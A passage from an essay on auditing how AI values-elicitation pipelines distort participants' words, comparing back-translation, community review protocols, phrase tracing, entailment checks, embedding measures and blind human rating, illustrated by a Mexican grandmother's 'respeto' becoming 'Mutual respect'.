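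These comparisons show which problems people notice, but not whether back-translation leads to a better questionnaire. Behr and Hanke cite two experiments on that question. Hagell and colleagues (2010) ran a randomized study of a Swedish version of a quality-of-life questionnaire for people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Cross-cultural adaption of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire* (Epstein, Osborne and colleagues, 2015) tested four French versions of one English questionnaire, produced with back-translation, an expert committee, both or neither. Epstein and colleagues randomly assigned the versions to 1,168 people with rheumatoid arthritis, 2,368 with chronic kidney failure and 538 with diabetes. Separately, 15 bilingual people compared the versions with the original.

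The bilingual raters ranked the committee versions best (p = 0.0026). The faults in the translations concerned style, intensity, frequency or time frame, breadth and meaning. Epstein and colleagues conclude that the committee helped make the content accurate, while back-translation had only a moderate impact.

The patients' answers didn't distinguish the four versions. In each, the questions grouped together as they should and related to the underlying traits in the same way. Perhaps the faults were too small to affect which boxes patients ticked. Faults that small could still matter in values elicitation, where the wording of a card is the result. A slight change of intensity may not affect how answers to a health questionnaire correlate, but changing "must" to "should" on a card gives an AI developer different guidance.

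*Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires* (Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017) describes a general consensus among the main organizations translating patient questionnaires that reviewing the back-translation is an important step. Its procedure also includes a pilot test with patients, so back-translation doesn't have to find every error. Back-translation does find gross errors. Brislin excluded two sets of Palauan essays from one analysis because several were almost incomprehensible, which anyone comparing the two English versions would notice.

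Coulthard argues that back-translation was only ever useful for this. It was built around students with imperfect English, so it detects poor command of a language rather than poor translation. When two expert translators worked on a questionnaire for Coulthard, a back-translation of an early draft revealed no problems they hadn't already discussed and missed many they had. One questionnaire is weak evidence, but the argument is good and applies to language models. Current models rarely write incomprehensible Spanish, and most of their remaining errors are probably the subtle kind that back-translation is worst at detecting. The method should be more useful for languages with little training data, where gross errors are more common.

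### Translating people's answers

Unlike questionnaires, participants' answers are not written with translation in mind, and they can be ungrammatical, ambiguous or a single word long. Behr's 2015 study is about such answers. In 2011, researchers surveyed people in Canada, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Spain and the United States about family and politics, and asked some of them to explain in their own words what they had in mind. The team planned to sort the explanations into categories but read only German and English, so it hired professional translators for the Danish, Hungarian and Spanish.

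Instead of relying on back-translation, the team gave the translators detailed instructions to preserve the meaning and the respondent's style, and not to replace foreign people or events with German equivalents. If an answer had two possible readings, the translator was to choose one tentatively and explain the other in a separate column. For example, a Spanish answer about leaving one's job without cause could mean quitting or just walking out for a while.

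Sorting the responses into categories then created problems that translation alone would not have. The researchers had one category for breaking the law and another for breaking rules, but Spanish respondents often wrote *normas*, which can mean either laws or rules. When the context didn't settle it, Behr's team used the more general category, then reran the analysis with the two categories merged to check that the choice made no difference. A values pipeline could do the same when it merges cards. If a participant's word fits two clusters, the auditor can check whether the final ranking depends on which one the software assigned it to.

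Danes who were asked which immigrants they had in mind often answered *Mellemøsten*, "the Middle East". The translator rendered this literally in German as *Mittlerer Osten*, which can extend to India and Nepal. The researchers noticed the error only because the term came up surprisingly often, and when they asked the translator, they got the right term, *Naher Osten*. Back-translation might well have missed this error, since a Danish speaker who translates *Mittlerer Osten* just as literally gets *Mellemøsten* again.

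### When a language model translates back

Language models make it cheap to back-translate every question and card. *Questionnaires for Everyone* (Haavisto and Welsch, 2024) describes an early attempt, a prototype in which DeepL, a translation program, translated in both directions and GPT-4 scored the translations. Paid participants used the tool on two short questionnaires, and the average scores were close to 100 out of 100, too high to tell good translations from very good ones. When one participant edited an item to preserve its original meaning, the tool recommended restoring the machine translation, which meant something else.

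Later studies measured what machine back-translation misses. *AskQE* (2025) planted serious errors in translations, used a machine to translate them back and asked GPT-4 whether each error was still identifiable. GPT-4 judged that 87% to 90% were, depending on the type of error. Machine back-translation can also introduce errors. In *Beg to Differ* (2025), a native Spanish speaker checked 30 texts that the model Command R+ had translated from Spanish into English and marked 2 as containing errors. With so few texts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%.

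In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) shows how much the result depends on what the back-translator was trained on. The test set consisted of farm machinery manuals in 24 languages, with 5,332 planted errors. Some translations had a wrong number or unit, some lacked a "not", and some had "should" or "may" in place of "must". A small language model, EuroLLM-1.7B, translated the altered passages back into English, and software checked whether the error was still visible. Oksanen then trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer and repeated the test.

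| Planted error still visible in the back-translation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All types except deleted conditions | 87% | 67% |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94% | 30% |
| Deleted "not" | 85% | 66% |
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% |

Meanwhile, the model's scores on standard measures of translation quality went up. It seems to have learned the usual wording of such manuals and reproduced it. On unaltered passages, the share of back-translations that copied the English manual word for word rose from 1.3% to 21.1%. If manuals normally use "must" in an instruction, a model that has seen hundreds of similar sentences is likely to write "must" even when the Finnish means "should".

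The worst result was for weakened obligations, which also matter greatly in values elicitation, where "You must never turn away a guest" might become "trying to be welcoming." A company that trained a model on thousands of values cards and then used it to back-translate new ones would be repeating Oksanen's experiment. The percentages probably wouldn't carry over, since EuroLLM-1.7B is tiny by current standards and manuals are far more repetitive than people's values.

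False alarms were also common. Before training, the method flagged 24% of passages that Oksanen hadn't altered. Suppose that 5 of every 100 translated cards contain an error, that the method catches 87% of them, and that it flags 24% of the other 95 cards. The auditor would then have about 27 flags to check, and only about 4 would be real errors. The true share of real errors among the flags could be higher, because some unaltered translations may already have contained errors.

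Back-translation catches fewer errors if one model translates in both directions. Brislin's safeguard was that the second translator had not seen the original. An auditor can imitate this by starting a new session, but the model will still tend to make the same errors. Suppose two people each confuse a certain pair of words 10% of the time, independently of each other. When the first makes the mistake, the second will reverse it, and so hide it, only 10% of the time. A model that always confuses the pair will hide the mistake every time. Planted errors can't reveal this problem, because the model didn't make them. The rates from *AskQE* and *INVAR-Agri* are therefore probably too optimistic for a pipeline that checks its own translations. An auditor should at least use a back-translator from a different developer, though models trained on much the same text will share some errors.

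It may be better to compare the translation directly with the original. Back-translation exists because the person comparing the texts knows only one language, and a multilingual model doesn't have that limitation. Oksanen also trained EuroLLM to read the English and the translation together and report any difference. Again excluding deleted conditions, its detection rate rose from 22% before training to 90% after, and it flagged only 3.4% of unaltered passages.

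Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, reached a similar result with much stronger models. Three models translated Buddhist scripture from Pali, an ancient Indian language, into English. GPT-5.5 then translated 3,000 of these translations back into Pali, under instructions not to reconstruct the source, and software measured how much of the original wording returned. This measure added only secondary information about which translations were bad. It worked better to have three models, including GPT-5.5, read the Pali and the English together and score each translation out of 100. Reviewing the worst-scoring tenth would have caught 81.6% of the major errors.

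That figure overstates how well direct scoring works, because the same three models had also decided which errors were major, with the help of a human translation. The back-translation measure was also at a disadvantage because it counted good synonyms as losses. But direct scoring also did best when compared with Metzger's own judgments of 500 translations. It did clearly worse when the scoring models were no stronger than the translating models, so a pipeline's own model is also a poor choice for direct scoring.

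People can read a back-translation, which is still one advantage it has over a score. Oksanen cites a study in which English speakers decided whether English-to-Spanish translations were fit to share. Back-translations improved their decisions more than any other kind of feedback, including a language model's explanations. In another study Oksanen cites, with 52 users, back-translation made people more confident but didn't improve their translations. Son (2018) argues in *Back translation as a documentation tool* that the method may still be useful for documenting a translation but not for controlling its quality. Such documentation is useful to an English-speaking team that wants to know roughly what its chatbot asked people in Tagalog.

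### Why *respeto* passes

Back-translating every text in the grandmother's case would not reveal that the pipeline recorded the wrong value. Her *respeto* became "respect", which translates back to *respeto*, and she would confirm this if the software showed it to her. The card "Mutual respect" becomes *Respeto mutuo* in Spanish and returns as "Mutual respect". "Healthy communication" also comes back unchanged.

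The first problem was that English "respect" covers both deference to elders and consideration between equals, just as "depressed" covers both a mood and an illness. The second was that the model chose the wrong sense when it wrote the English card from English text, a step with no translation to check. More skillful translators in both directions would have made the match even closer. A note of the kind Behr asked for, saying that *respeto* here means what a child owes his elders, could have prevented the error, but such a note belongs in the first translation.

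Back-translation cannot detect distortions that happen within one language. Elicitation often involves no translation, as in the American trial of Moral Graph Elicitation and the writing experiment with Indian participants. An auditor could have an English card translated into Hindi and back, but that would only test the Hindi translator.

This can mislead an auditor who compares groups. Suppose a project interviews Mexicans in Spanish and Nigerians in English, and reports the number of flags for each group. The Mexicans will have some flags, many of them false, and the Nigerians will have none. The pipeline would appear to treat the Nigerians better, even if it had rewritten their values more heavily.

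## Review by native speakers and by members of the participants' communities

A Spanish speaker who read the grandmother's interview next to her card could notice that the interview is about obeying elders while the card is about healthy communication. Back-translation can't reveal that mismatch. Behr's native speakers found problems that back-translation had missed in much the same way. But fluency in Spanish may not be enough to judge whether a card reflects someone's values.

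### Knowing the language and knowing the life

Reviewing a card takes both language competence and community competence, and many people have only one. Language competence means knowing what a person's words can mean. Community competence means knowing the life those words refer to, such as who in a family may contradict whom or who pays for a wedding.

A reviewer who works as a translator in Madrid would notice if the chatbot called the grandmother *tú*. But *respeto* is an everyday word in Madrid too, and she would understand it through the families she knows. If a ten-year-old in those families may argue with his grandmother as long as he is polite, the card "Respeto mutuo" would look like a fair summary to her, and because her Spanish is perfect, she would have no sign that she was guessing.

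A woman who left Mexico for Chicago 35 years ago has a different problem, because she knows Mexican life as it was then. Screening reviewers by nationality may recruit many people like her. *CuRe* (2025), a test of image generators, hired raters this way and found that they identified more with their country of nationality than with the country they lived in, especially if they came from Africa, Asia or South America. They were probably immigrants. Customs change while emigrants are away. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in South Asia where one participant recalled a mother and grandmother who covered their heads, and said that village women in Punjab no longer do. But an emigrant to the United States may be unusually good at spotting American assumptions on a card, because she had to learn them.

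The need for community reviewers is easiest to overlook for participants who answer in English, like the Nigerians in the earlier example, because any English speaker seems qualified to review their cards. *Data Caricatures* (2025) had annotators judge texts in African American Language and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed fairly well on whether a text was in the dialect (0.75) and whether it read like a native speaker's (0.62). They agreed little on whether it was appropriate (0.19), and no more than chance on whether it reinforced a stereotype (−0.02). The low figures rest on less data, but they suggest that a panel can judge language reliably without reliably judging how a text portrays people.

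### TRAPD, adapted to values cards

Survey researchers already have a good procedure for language review, called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). Behr and Zabal (2020) set out the steps in *Documenting Survey Translation*. Two translators work independently, then meet a reviewer to reconcile their versions. Someone makes the final decisions, members of the target population try out the questionnaire, and the team documents the process.

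The meetings can be long. For the US National Survey of Family Growth, a committee with one Mexican, one Puerto Rican and one Peruvian translator spent 21 hours on 503 pages. The documentation only needs to cover difficult decisions, such as a Dutch team's choice to replace "walking around the block" with walking 150 meters because Dutch streets don't form regular blocks. Behr and Zabal say that translators need clear instructions and extra pay to write such notes.

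A team can spend hours on a questionnaire because thousands of people answer the same text. An elicitation pipeline writes a new card for almost every participant, so the full procedure would suit the cards that remain after merging (85 in the American trial) and a random sample of the others.

| Step | Questionnaire | Rewritten value |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Two translators each translate the text | Two bilingual people each write an English card from the Spanish interview, without seeing the model's card |
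| Review | They reconcile their versions with a reviewer | They compare their cards with each other, then with the model's |
| Adjudication | One person makes the final decisions | One person accepts the model's card, rejects it or leaves the question open |
| Pretesting | Members of the target population answer the questions | People from the participant's community read the card and say what someone who held this value would do |
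| Documentation | The team records difficulties and adaptations | The team records the Spanish words, the readings it rejected and why |

Having two people write cards is expensive, but it shows how much cards vary when no model is involved. If the two human cards differ from each other as much as they differ from the model's, the model's card is not unusual. If both human cards are about obeying elders and the model's is about mutual respect, the interview is unlikely to have caused the difference. The two writers could still miss the same things, since people who can write good cards in a second language tend to have spent many years in school.

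Teams with little time or money may shorten the procedure, as Metheney and Yehle (2024) point out in *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name up to five aspects of each of 282 survey questions that would be hard to translate. The answers included useful warnings about formality and about concepts that don't exist in the other language. A reviewer could use such a list to decide where to look first, but its length would be a poor measure of how many problems there are, because a model asked for up to five difficulties will probably name five.

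### The Swedish carpool

The Attribution Questionnaire is an American survey that measures stigma toward people with mental illness. McAllister, Burström and Corrigan (2021), in *Cultural adaptation and validation of the Attribution Questionnaire*, describe how they prepared it for Swedish psychiatrists and general practitioners. After a professional had translated it, a committee of psychiatrists, psychologists, general practitioners, researchers and social insurance officials discussed each item. They looked for four kinds of equivalence, which health researchers had recommended in *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* (1993):

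- **Semantic:** the translation means what the original meant.
- **Idiomatic:** the translator has found a substitute for any expression that doesn't translate.
- **Experiential:** the situation occurs in everyday life in the new country.
- **Conceptual:** the words stand for the same concept in both cultures.

One item read "I would share a carpool with (name) each day". The committee agreed that Swedes don't carpool, though they might casually give someone a lift when it suits the driver. The team changed the item to giving the person a ride, but three experts who tested it still found it odd. In the final version, the team asked how likely the doctor would be to drive the person to work if the two could meet. The committee also thought that the Swedish words for "angry", "irritated" and "aggravated" were too similar to justify three separate questions. Doctors in the pilot found the repetition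 frustrating, and the final scale had two anger items.

McAllister and colleagues conclude that the committee found the semantic problems and the back-translation didn't. The comparison was hardly fair, because they had chosen to rely on the committee and ordered the back-translation after the committee had reworked the carpool item. Epstein's experiment is better evidence that committees help. But even an earlier back-translation would almost certainly have missed the problem with that item, which was that it didn't fit how Swedes get to work. A good Swedish translation of "carpool" comes back as "carpool" whether or not Swedes commute that way.

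The committee missed things too. A few of the 22 doctors in the pilot remarked that the survey clearly came from somewhere else. McAllister and colleagues also acknowledge that they could have included people who had experienced mental illness. The gap may not have mattered much for this questionnaire, since the respondents were doctors and the committee included doctors, which gave it community competence as well as language competence. A committee of professionals reviewing a grandmother's values would have only language competence.

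### Do insiders judge better than outsiders?

To find out whether insiders understand people better, a researcher needs to know what those people meant. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 American social media users share 729 of their own posts and mark which of 27 emotions each one expressed. For each post, three raters who matched the user in age group, gender and race tried to identify the user's emotions, as did three raters who differed from the user on at least two of these traits.

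Li and colleagues scored the raters with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the author's emotions that a rater found with the share of the rater's guesses that were right. Insiders scored 0.32, outsiders 0.28 and language models 0.40. The insiders' advantage over outsiders was statistically significant but small, and on average they found only 29% of the emotions that the authors had marked. People who share the same three traits may have little else in common, so a participant's neighbor would probably do better than these insiders did. A full interview also reveals more than a post. Even so, an insider's reading is a poor substitute for asking the participant.

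Outsiders can also err in either direction. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated online content about Asians as less toxic than insiders did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. An auditor therefore can't correct for outsiders' errors by making them all a little more sensitive. An outsider might not notice that the grandmother's deference is missing from a card, or might object to a card that faithfully includes it because deference sounds oppressive.

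Recruiting members of a community may not be enough to get judgments that reflect their experience. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, asked 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate how harmful ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender were. The half with direct experience of the topic said the posts felt more relevant to them, but didn't rate the posts as any more or less harmful than the other half did.

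A conversation with a chatbot beforehand changed how people rated the posts. Some raters first read about a public dispute and answered the chatbot's questions about their own experience. The software turned their answers into a short first-person story that they could consult while rating. Their average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for those who went straight to the posts. They also agreed with each other less, although agreement was close to chance in both groups. Munir and colleagues take the lower agreement as evidence that people were drawing on their own lives, since raters who were just trying to please the researchers should have agreed more.

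That is plausible, but nothing in the study shows whose ratings were right, and reviewers who have just been talking about their own experience might see distortions that aren't there. An auditor using the method should also replace the chatbot, because it interviews people and rewrites their answers, which is the process under audit.

The workshops in South Asia give a better idea of what insiders notice. Qadri and colleagues asked 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka to evaluate AI-generated images of their own cultures. One objected to people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. Another said that women go to the Press Club to protest, but the women in the picture were wearing jewelry and looked ready for a picnic. Each object in these images could be accurate while the scene is wrong. A values card could have the same problem if every item sounded reasonable but nobody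 who followed the first would follow the third.

No outsiders took part for comparison, so the study did not test the participants' belief that foreigners would miss these errors. The participants' own knowledge also had limits. One Pakistani participant said people in Skardu, in the north, celebrate the Nauroz festival with egg-breaking contests, but another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi.

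### A protocol for community review

The best precedent for checking rewritten values is STELA, a Google DeepMind project described by Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024). It recruited 44 Americans for eight focus groups, each made up of women, Latinos, African Americans or Southeast Asians. Participants rated sample chatbot replies privately, discussed them, and then rated them again. Two of the researchers turned the comments into rules. For example, a complaint that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgmental. After merging similar rules, they had 38.

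Four outside experts then compared the rules with the participants' statements and commented on how faithful the rules were. A separate review covered law, safety and human rights. Bergman and colleagues kept its suggestions out of the final rules because that review wasn't meant to defer to the participants. An audit should also keep these two kinds of review separate. A reviewer who thinks a grandmother is wrong about children can still judge whether the card records her view correctly. But STELA's reviewers were experts on harms to each group, and ordinary members of the groups did not check the rules.

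Projects that recruit ordinary members mostly screen them by residence and ancestry. *JuICE* (2026) required reviewers to have spent half their lives in the country, *CultureScore* (2026) required them to be nationals who still lived there, and *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) required ten years' residence and two native parents. These rules exclude people who don't know the country, but they don't guarantee that a reviewer knows the subject of a given card. For the grandmother's card, it matters more that a reviewer has helped to raise children in a similar town. A sensible panel might include another grandmother, a parent of the next generation and someone from a different part of Mexico.

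Many of these projects also require reviewers to know English, which an audit can avoid by dividing the work. A translator writes a Spanish version of the English card, with notes wherever the English is ambiguous, and a second translator checks it. The community reviewers then work entirely in Spanish. The review could go as follows:

1. Some reviewers read the original statement and the question that prompted it, but not the card. They say what the speaker would want in a concrete case. For instance, the grandmother tells the boy to turn off the computer and he thinks this is unfair. What should he do?
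2. Other reviewers see only the card and answer the same question.
3. Everyone then sees both texts and marks the card as faithful, changed or unsure. If it has changed, they say what is missing, added or weaker, and how much it matters.
4. The reviewers discuss the cards they disagree about, with a member of the community leading the discussion. Then each of them answers step 3 again in private.

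If reviewers who read the statement say the boy should turn off the computer, and those who read the card say he should explain how he feels, the card has changed the advice. Their answers can reveal this even if they know nothing about cultural distortion. Keeping the texts separate at first also matters because reading a fluent card influences what reviewers look for in the interview.

The form for step 3 resembles the one in *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, where reviewers choose between appropriate, inappropriate and unsure, name the kind of problem and rate its severity. Those who are unsure must also explain why. Requiring reasons is useful, but people can't always give them. Participants in the South Asian workshops sometimes knew that an image was wrong but could only say "there's a vibe". An auditor could accept an example or a corrected card instead of a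 reason, and keep a separate list of unexplained flags.

Reviewers should also be able to object to the questions. *CultureScore* let raters mark questions as irrelevant to their culture. German raters found 93% of the questions about behavior relevant, while Japanese raters found only 44% relevant. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) goes further by having community members and health specialists develop the evaluation categories together.

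### Recording disagreement

Taking a majority vote would waste much of what community reviewers know. Suppose that a third of the community would recognize what is wrong with a card, perhaps because it concerns a custom of one region. If the auditor picks $n$ reviewers at random, the chance that at least one of them notices is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n$$

If each reviewer independently has a one-in-three chance of noticing a distortion, the chance that at least one notices is 70% for three reviewers and 87% for five. The chance that a majority notices is 26% for three and 21% for five, so the larger panel does worse under a majority vote. But acting on every flag would cause many false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of faithful cards, three reviewers will between them flag 27%. A single flag should therefore lead to a discussion that decides what happens to the card.

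People can settle some disagreements by sharing what they know, as the Pakistani participants did about Nauroz, but other disagreements remain. Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, collected 29,214 ratings of how appropriate AI answers were for an Arabic-speaking audience, each with a written reason. Three native speakers, usually from different regions, rated each answer from 1 to 5. Their ratings were within a point of each other on about 74% of the answers. But the 50 most disputed answers each received both a 1 and a 5, and the reasons on both sides were nearly always coherent. The raters mostly disagreed about whether a good answer should take an explicit Arab-Islamic position or give a balanced account.

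An average of 3 would not describe any of these people. For each disputed card, the auditor should keep each person's answers from before and after the discussion, along with their reasons, and record whether new information resolved the disagreement. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, reports cases with no majority as a separate category. If two readings of a statement remain after the discussion, the auditor should class the card as undetermined until someone can ask the participant.

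### Objections to community review

Reviewers tend to be more educated, more urban and younger than the people whose words they judge. All ten reviewers in *LLMs as Cultural Archives* had degrees, as did all 110 people who wrote prompts for Altinisik and colleagues. *VideoNorms* (2025) used three Americans and three Chinese, all graduates in their twenties. In *JuICE*, 13 of the 14 reviewers from Bangladesh were men, and 10 of the 14 were under 25. Such reviewers may understand the grandmother's word but still share the assumptions about children in the model's output.

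This objection is correct about current practice, but much of the problem comes from recruiting online and requiring English. Dropping the English requirement helps, as does having someone read the texts aloud to reviewers who don't read easily. Local partners can find people an online platform would miss, though partners who start from their own professional networks will mostly find people like themselves. An auditor should at least report reviewers' age, schooling and hometown next to the participants', and check whether older or less educated reviewers flag different cards.

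A harder problem is that reviewers may correct a dissenting participant toward what the group is supposed to think. Imagine another Mexican grandmother, who says children should answer back because she never could. The model writes an accurate card about the child's own voice, and a reviewer flags it, believing no grandmother would say that. If the auditor acts on the flag, the review introduces a distortion.

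Reviewers could easily mark down a card that faithfully records a view unusual in the participant's community. In the Pakistani workshop, a woman said she wouldn't expect an image of a bazaar to show a woman in a crop top, "even though that is very me". She later argued that images should represent the culture rather than a small minority of women. Altinisik and colleagues told their raters to mark answers down for violating widely recognized community norms. That instruction makes sense for testing a chatbot that serves the whole community, but in an audit it would lead raters to penalize every faithful card from a dissenter.

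Changing the instructions solves part of the problem. They should ask reviewers to judge what the individual participant meant, and reviewers should see her words before anyone mentions what is typical. The auditor can measure how much of the problem remains by including faithful cards from known dissenters and checking whether reviewers flag them more often than other participants' faithful cards.

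Ambiguous statements will still cause trouble, because reviewers have to fill the gaps with assumptions, just as the model does. Theirs are merely closer to the views of most participants. If 90% of grandmothers in a town expect obedience, a reviewer who always assumes it will be wrong about the other 10%. Where the interview doesn't settle the question, the reviewer's knowledge of the community is a reason to ask the participant again rather than to rewrite her card.

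Some critics object that nobody has the authority to speak for a culture. *GENDIS* says that its small panels can't fully represent India, Kenya or Nigeria. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which is about slurs that groups have reclaimed for their own use, argues that even comparing insiders with outsiders oversimplifies a community, because insiders disagree among themselves. People in official positions may be worse reviewers. One workshop participant in Pakistan expected ambassadors to want "whitewashed" images of the country, but preferred images with stray cats and electricity poles.

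The objection is right about approval, since consulting three people doesn't entitle a project to announce that "the Mexican community endorses these cards." But a reviewer can give evidence without speaking for a community. If a woman says that in her town *respeto* means not answering back, other people from the town can confirm or dispute it. The auditor should attribute the claim to her, report where she lives and who disagreed, and give the grandmother's own account of what she meant more weight than any reviewer's.

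Some communities have recognized bodies, such as councils of elders, that decide what outsiders may record. A project should get their permission where community members expect it. Permission to publish a card doesn't mean the card is accurate.

Community review takes a lot of work, some of it unpleasant. The ratings that Altinisik and colleagues collected took about 2,000 hours. Pay varies widely. STELA paid $75 an hour, while *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) gave people in India a voucher for 500 rupees, roughly $6, for a two-hour focus group. Bergman and colleagues warn that participatory methods can be extractive, with communities improving a product that mainly benefits its developer. A project can reduce this unfairness by paying for preparation, discussion and written notes as well as ratings, and by telling reviewers what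 it changed in response to their reviews.

Reviewers may also have to read about a stranger's abortion, marriage or loss of faith. STELA used content warnings, made the questions about sample replies optional and toned down the worst material, but an auditor can't tone down an original statement without defeating the purpose of the check. Review also poses a risk to participants, because the best reviewer for the grandmother's card is someone from her own town, who is also most likely to recognize her. The auditor should ask participants beforehand whether people from their community may read their words. If someone agrees only if no neighbor sees them, the auditor will have to settle for a reviewer from the next town.

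## Comparing participants' original words with the model's output

A project with thousands of participants can't find a local reviewer for every card. Comparing what people said with what the pipeline recorded takes less local knowledge, and software can do part of it. The only requirement is that the project has kept the original statements in their original language.

### Tracing phrases

The simplest method, tracing, is to look in the transcript for the words that support each phrase of the rewritten value. An auditor needs only the transcript and a few minutes per card. A phrase without a source is an addition. Checking each important phrase in the transcript against the card reveals omissions. For example, the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card insisted that it should apply only to Christians, but her card doesn't include that condition.

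In the grandmother's case, neither the child's own voice nor the word "mutual" has a source in the interview. She did say *respeto*, so an auditor working quickly would accept "respect" as sourced. Tracing is good at finding material the model added, but it can miss a word whose meaning has changed.

Recording who used a phrase first also helps. If the chatbot suggested that the boy should feel heard and the grandmother answered "yes, of course", the transcript supports attributing the phrase to her only weakly, because she agreed to it but didn't introduce it.

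### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Natural language inference models are trained to classify pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. A two-way test checks whether the card follows from the original statement and whether the statement follows from the card. Together, the two results indicate what kind of change occurred, as some of the earlier invented examples show.

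| Original statement | Rewritten value | Card follows from statement? | Statement follows from card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A child owes his elders *respeto*." | Parent and child respect each other | No | No |
| "I ask my grandfather before I sell land." | Asking my grandfather, then checking that the decision feels right to me | No | Yes |
| "The eldest son pays for his sisters' weddings." | Supporting one's family | Yes | No |
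| "You must never turn away a guest." | Trying to be welcoming | Yes | No |

If the software works from an English translation of the grandmother's words, her second answer probably becomes "yes", since a boy in a mutually respectful family has presumably learned respect. The first answer stays "no", so the card is still flagged.

Weakened and vague cards are harder to detect. They fail only in the last column, where nearly every faithful card also fails because any card leaves things out. An auditor can't treat each of these failures as a distortion, but can check whether they are more common for one group.

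Evidence on how well the models do this is mixed. *D-Judge* (2026) tested 100 rewritten chatbot replies and found that two-way entailment agreed with people's judgments better than embedding similarity did. But the people were judging whether a reply still gave the same amount of usable information, which is a narrower question than whether it expresses the same value. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found entailment less dependable. Given one faithful rewrite of an instruction and one that broke its meaning, an entailment model ranked them correctly 83% of the time on one set of texts, but 53% of the time, about chance, on a separately written set. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes an easy precaution: run two models and use the cases where they disagree to set the margin of error.

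### Embedding distance and direction

Embedding distance takes very little compute per card. Software converts the participant's words and the card's text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and calculates their cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, and the distance is 1 minus the similarity.

The similarity score depends more on topic and wording than on meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants, identical except that funding "may be available" in one and "may very well be available" in the other. Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of the sentences raised it to 0.98.

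Frias examined a working AI system that used embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The check accepted any rewrite with a similarity above 0.60. It accepted all 15 faithful rewrites and all 56 that broke the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Its scores were among the least informative when "must" became "should", the same change that a trained back-translator tended to hide in Oksanen's manuals.

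Frias explains that changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase replaces most of the words. When the amount of rewording was the same, the two best embedding models ranked reversals below paraphrases 79% to 90% of the time. The embeddings therefore capture some information about meaning, but no single cutoff separated reversals from paraphrases well. Each condition had only ten pairs of texts.

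Values cards have a different version of the same problem because they reword almost everything. The card "Mutual respect" shares its main word with the English translation of the grandmother's answer, while a faithful card, such as "How a boy answers his elders", might share no important words with it. An auditor who sorted cards by their distance from the original answer could well end up investigating the faithful card rather than "Mutual respect".

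Direction is more useful than distance for comparing groups. If $e(o_i)$ and $e(r_i)$ are the embeddings of participant $i$'s original statement and rewritten value, the difference between them is an arrow from one to the other. The consistency of a group's arrows is

$$C_g = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{i \in g} \left[e(r_i) - e(o_i)\right] \right\rVert}{\sum_{i \in g} \left\lVert e(r_i) - e(o_i) \right\rVert}$$

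$C_g$ is 0 if the changes cancel out and 1 if they all point in the same direction. One participant's change reveals little, but 100 similar changes would suggest a systematic shift. The shift could still be harmless, because turning a conversation into a card with a title and a list moves every participant's text in the same direction. To separate the effect of format from changes in content, the auditor needs people to write cards in the same format from the same interviews.

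### Blind side-by-side rating

Human rating is the most expensive method. In a blind side-by-side comparison, a rater reads an original statement next to one or more rewritten values, without knowing who or what wrote them, and judges whether the meaning is the same. For the grandmother, a Spanish-speaking rater might read her interview and two cards in random order, the model's "Mutual respect" and a human-written card about answering one's elders, then pick the one closer to what she said. If raters usually preferred the human-written card for Mexican participants but had no preference for American ones, this would be evidence of differential distortion.

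Raters vary widely in strictness. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-technology researchers compared scientific claims with slightly reworded versions, without knowing which kind of rewording each one was. They considered the meaning preserved in 81.8% of their judgments overall, but one rater saw a change of meaning in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%, even though the software highlighted the altered words. If the strict rater judged all the Mexican cards and the lenient one all the American cards, their ratings could differ by 28 percentage points even if the pipeline treated both groups identically. Each rater should therefore judge cards from both groups. Where nobody speaks both languages, all the raters can judge a shared set of translated pairs to show how strict each of them is.

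Small samples are another common weakness. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) relied mainly on embedding similarity to show that rewrites kept the original meaning, and four of its authors also rated 20 pairs of texts. Even if raters find no changes in meaning in 20 pairs, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

### People and models revising the same essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, by Marwa Abdulhai, Isadora White and colleagues, compares essays in several ways. In a trial, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the 55 had the model write little or none of their text, and the rest relied on it heavily.

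The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them as the other group. Light users' essays resembled those written without AI.

The trial randomly assigned access to the model, but participants with access chose whether to rely on it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write, and might have written neutral essays without it. The trial also used GPT-4o to classify which essays were neutral. It is therefore only moderate evidence that the model changed what people argued.

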